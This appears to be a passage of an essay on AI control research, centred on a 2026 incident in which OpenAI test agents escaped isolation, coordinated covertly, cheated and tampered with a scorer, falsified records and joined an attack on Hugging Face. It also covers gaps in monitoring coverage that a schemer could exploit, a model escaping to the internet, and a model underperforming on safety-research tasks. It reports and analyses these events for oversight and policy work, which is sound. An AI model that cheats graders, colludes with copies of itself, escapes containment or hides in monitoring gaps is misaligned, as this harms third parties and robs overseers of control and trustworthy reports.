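One researcher who had spent three months on a control project went further and asked whether the field was pursuing the wrong goal. The researcher compared control with interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction after concluding that improving a popular technical score had not brought it closer to making AI go well. Control researchers also favour one measure in their papers, a curve that shows how much usefulness a developer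 must give up for each gain in safety. The researcher feared that people could keep improving this curve without getting any faster at catching a scheming model in a real company.

The critic wanted to shorten the time between a model's first bad action and its removal. After a monitor flags a model, a company may spend weeks on investigation, escalation and legal review while the model keeps working. The critic also thought control papers focused too much on models already in use. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's researchers reported that models in training had diverted the company's chips to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The researchers caught this during training, before any customer used the models.

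A reader replied that control, as its founders conceived it, is mostly useful when models are scheming. Today's models probably aren't, so nobody should expect much benefit yet. This is a fair defence of research on future schemers, and the critic had acknowledged that some control papers already dealt with earlier stages and with delays. But it doesn't address the critic's point about speed, because a company that takes three weeks to remove a misbehaving model in 2026 will not be able to remove a scheming one in an hour.

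### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Over the week from 7 July, about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

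Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably done it. There had been earlier signs. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, together with Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI to find out why the agents had behaved this way. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared on 26 August 2026. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents discovered a general way to cheat on the test within hours. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers that plainly came from cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn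 how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some joined to get the solutions to their tasks or access to shared computers.

One of the investigators had expected to find only a few agents stealing the answers. To her, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier. She was judging how organised and ambitious the agents were, and nobody found them trying to take over anything larger than a test.

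### Whether this was the threat control was designed for

OpenAI's agents closely resembled the model Greenblatt had described to Filan two years before, which exploited how it was graded but which he would not have called a schemer. Samuel Hammond draws a similar distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, between AI that merely misbehaves, as OpenAI's agents did, and a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control.

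The agents did resemble schemers in some ways. They cooperated although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and they tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, in some cases by falsifying parts of their own records. They don't fit Mallen's description perfectly either. Some agents agreed to end their own attempts early so that the others could learn from what happened, which is strange for a model trying only to score well on its own task. At least one agent refused to join in and called the activity malicious.

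Control covers more than scheming, however. It is meant for any AI that tries to get around its developer's safety measures, as these agents did. OpenAI therefore needed control here even though its agents had a fairly petty motive. Control researchers had also been reasonable to assume that copies of a model might cooperate, which could have looked too pessimistic before July.

In another respect the case was easy to investigate. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, so they left more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators could read the reasoning behind their actions in about 1,300 transcripts. The same investigator thought the agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of the scorer. If their reasoning had been unreadable, the investigators would still have known about the break-in but could only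 have guessed at the motive. Bhatt's warning therefore applies to investigating incidents as well as preventing them.

The investigators couldn't determine whether better control would have stopped the attack, because they had agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and not the effectiveness of the safeguards. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American plane crash investigators have.

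METR has since asked for something closer to that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Such an investigation could find out why the models cheated, which is a question about alignment that can't be answered by improving control.

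### Gaps in the monitoring

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring of agents on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its internal monitoring system. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the system could monitor only 75% to 94% of the internal activity of agents running on GPT-5.5 or a comparable or stronger model. They also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times'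 *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

How much the missing 6% to 25% of coverage matters depends on the AI's motives. Suppose monitors catch 90% of the bad actions they see. If a careless or greedy model misbehaves evenly across all its work, OpenAI would catch about 85% of its bad actions at the higher estimate of coverage (94%) and about 68% at the lower one (75%). Control was designed for schemers, and a schemer that knew where the gap was would do all its harm there, so OpenAI would catch none of it.

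After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

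An hour is much shorter than the weeks that control's critic had worried about. That speed would probably have been useful in July, when more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. But the hour starts only when a monitor notices something, and OpenAI's agents had already been exchanging messages for two months.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. That is more than many people expected a company to commit, though it isn't directly comparable to the founders' guess that control would take 10% of a company's resources. One idea from the opening talk at ControlConf was that the field lacked companies willing to trade capability for safety more than it lacked safety techniques. OpenAI's conduct supports this, since it already knew how to monitor agents in June and applied that knowledge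 far more widely within five weeks of the attack.

### Pauses and restarts

Redwood's founders originally hoped that catching an AI in a serious attack would lead to a halt. Shlegeris later doubted that companies would take even the steps he considered reasonable, such as announcing the incident, stopping nearly all use of such models and letting independent experts judge whether to restart.

OpenAI announced the incident and stopped its leading models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let projects resume one by one as it secured them. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August and began to release Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks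 after the attack.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

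Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was the closest OpenAI came to the promise the founders had wanted from companies, which was to stop using any model they caught misbehaving.

The two training pauses together lasted about 25 days, longer than a cynic would have predicted but far shorter than the founders had hoped. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart. In August, it asked for more evidence of alignment before continuing its largest run, but the October restart depended mainly on better containment, and nobody had shown that the models had lost their tendency to cheat. Shlegeris's later guess was therefore about right. The comparison is limited, though, because OpenAI had not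 caught a schemer. Clear evidence that a model was plotting against the company might frighten its leaders more than an elaborate attempt to cheat on a test, or they might explain it away in the same way.

### What governments did

Several commentators, including the policy institute IAPS, called the attack a warning shot. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* pointed out that American companies had no federal duty to report on their internal models or on incidents involving them. The public learned of this attack because the agents had harmed another company, which disclosed it.

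US lawmakers responded quickly, mostly by questioning OpenAI. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was investigating the company. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October and said it was reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries from senators of both parties.

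In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The article also mentions several calls from AI executives and employees for the government to intervene. In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a new version of a bill that would require AI developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and submit to audits.

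It is hard to say how much of this the attack caused. Axios reported that the commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Astral Codex Ten cautioned that it might be too soon to credit the attack for the bill. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but a single poll can't show whether the attack changed opinions. President Trump continued to resist calls for a slowdown. By late October, the incidents had led to investigations and a bill, but no national limit on how companies train or test their models.

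Jan Kulveit's supporters can point out that control had failed to stop the incident that alarmed Washington. If OpenAI's monitors had caught the agents on the first day, senators would probably never have heard of them. A less prominent case supports this reading. On 20 July, OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused access to a different internal model after new kinds of failure, then restored limited access with better monitoring. That model had escaped its test environment and posted code to a public project, according to the notes to Redwood Research's podcast *The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident*. Any political response to that disclosure is hard to find, though OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack a day later may have overshadowed it.

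Greenblatt's supporters can cite the September escape. OpenAI contained it, disclosed it publicly and stopped training for 11 days, which shows that a company can catch an incident early and still treat it as a warning. OpenAI might have done less if the events of July had not already put it under scrutiny. Since July, it has also reviewed old records and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of the public would not have known about these cases. This suggests that requiring companies to search for and report such incidents would produce plenty of warnings without leaving the AI uncontrolled.

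Better control had not made incidents rare by October. Engadget reported that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites that month, and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

### What went out of date and what lasted

Some AI control results go out of date quickly. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. By the time they published their findings on 22 October, their coverage figures no longer matched the system in use. OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and the company will probably have to refit these for each new model. Monitors that read chains of thought work only as long as models keep writing down the relevant reasoning.

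The founders' argument that people can play the hostile model's part is also becoming outdated. AI now helps with much of this work, and in September OpenAI used teams of agents for it. Agents can try far more attacks than people, but a tester that is itself untrusted might hold back. Astra had already done worse on coding tasks when researchers described them as safety research. OpenAI's failure to find an easy, hidden way out is therefore somewhat less reassuring, even if Astra's underperformance had no sinister cause.

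The people who trained in control research have stayed useful for longer. By the time OpenAI needed someone to read through its agents' reasoning in August, Greenblatt had spent three years thinking about how models might cooperate against their developers. Redwood Research has also started to review companies' safety evidence from outside. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of a training mistake and offers similar reviews to other companies. People who can tell whether a company's evidence supports its claims will still be useful even if models' reasoning stops being readable.

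Tests go out of date sooner than the arrangements for running them. A sabotage evaluation needs new tasks whenever models outgrow the old ones, but its design can stay the same. METR has also reused the practice of working inside a company. It examined Anthropic's monitoring in the spring and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in August, then used a similar arrangement in the autumn to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms still favour the company. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the summer pilot, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

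Company rules can also outlast the models that prompted them. OpenAI's monitoring requirement applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, so it will automatically cover the next one. But it has no upper capability limit, so it could remain in force long after the monitoring has stopped working. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends the company's risk assessments to some models that it uses only internally, where they might evade oversight. This is a lasting change in scope, since companies had mostly assessed safety at release.

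It is uncertain how much credit the control agenda deserves for this. After July, OpenAI arranged its networks so that breaking one barrier would not by itself give a model access to the internet. Security engineers have followed this principle for decades, and any competent one might have recommended it after such an attack. The agenda's more distinctive idea was that a company should treat its own model as a possible attacker before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI had accepted this for some of its systems by April, but applied it to nearly all its advanced ones only after an attack.

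Safety cases may turn out to be the most useful thing that carries over. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which Shlegeris co-wrote, sketched how a developer could argue that its AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The developer could show that the AI was unable to scheme, that it could do no serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would stop it. These arguments don't depend on a particular model, and a developer can replace the evidence for each as AI changes.

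In 2024 people mostly imagined safety cases for finished models. The attack on Hugging Face took place during testing, and Alibaba's models had mined cryptocurrency during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that these stages need separate attention because a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training. A safety case for training would have to cover a model that becomes more capable during the run, so the developer would need to repeat its tests throughout, as Redwood had suggested in 2024, and agree in advance what result would stop the run. OpenAI did part of this in August when it held back its largest run until smaller ones had given it more evidence, but it did not let outsiders decide whether the evidence was good enough.
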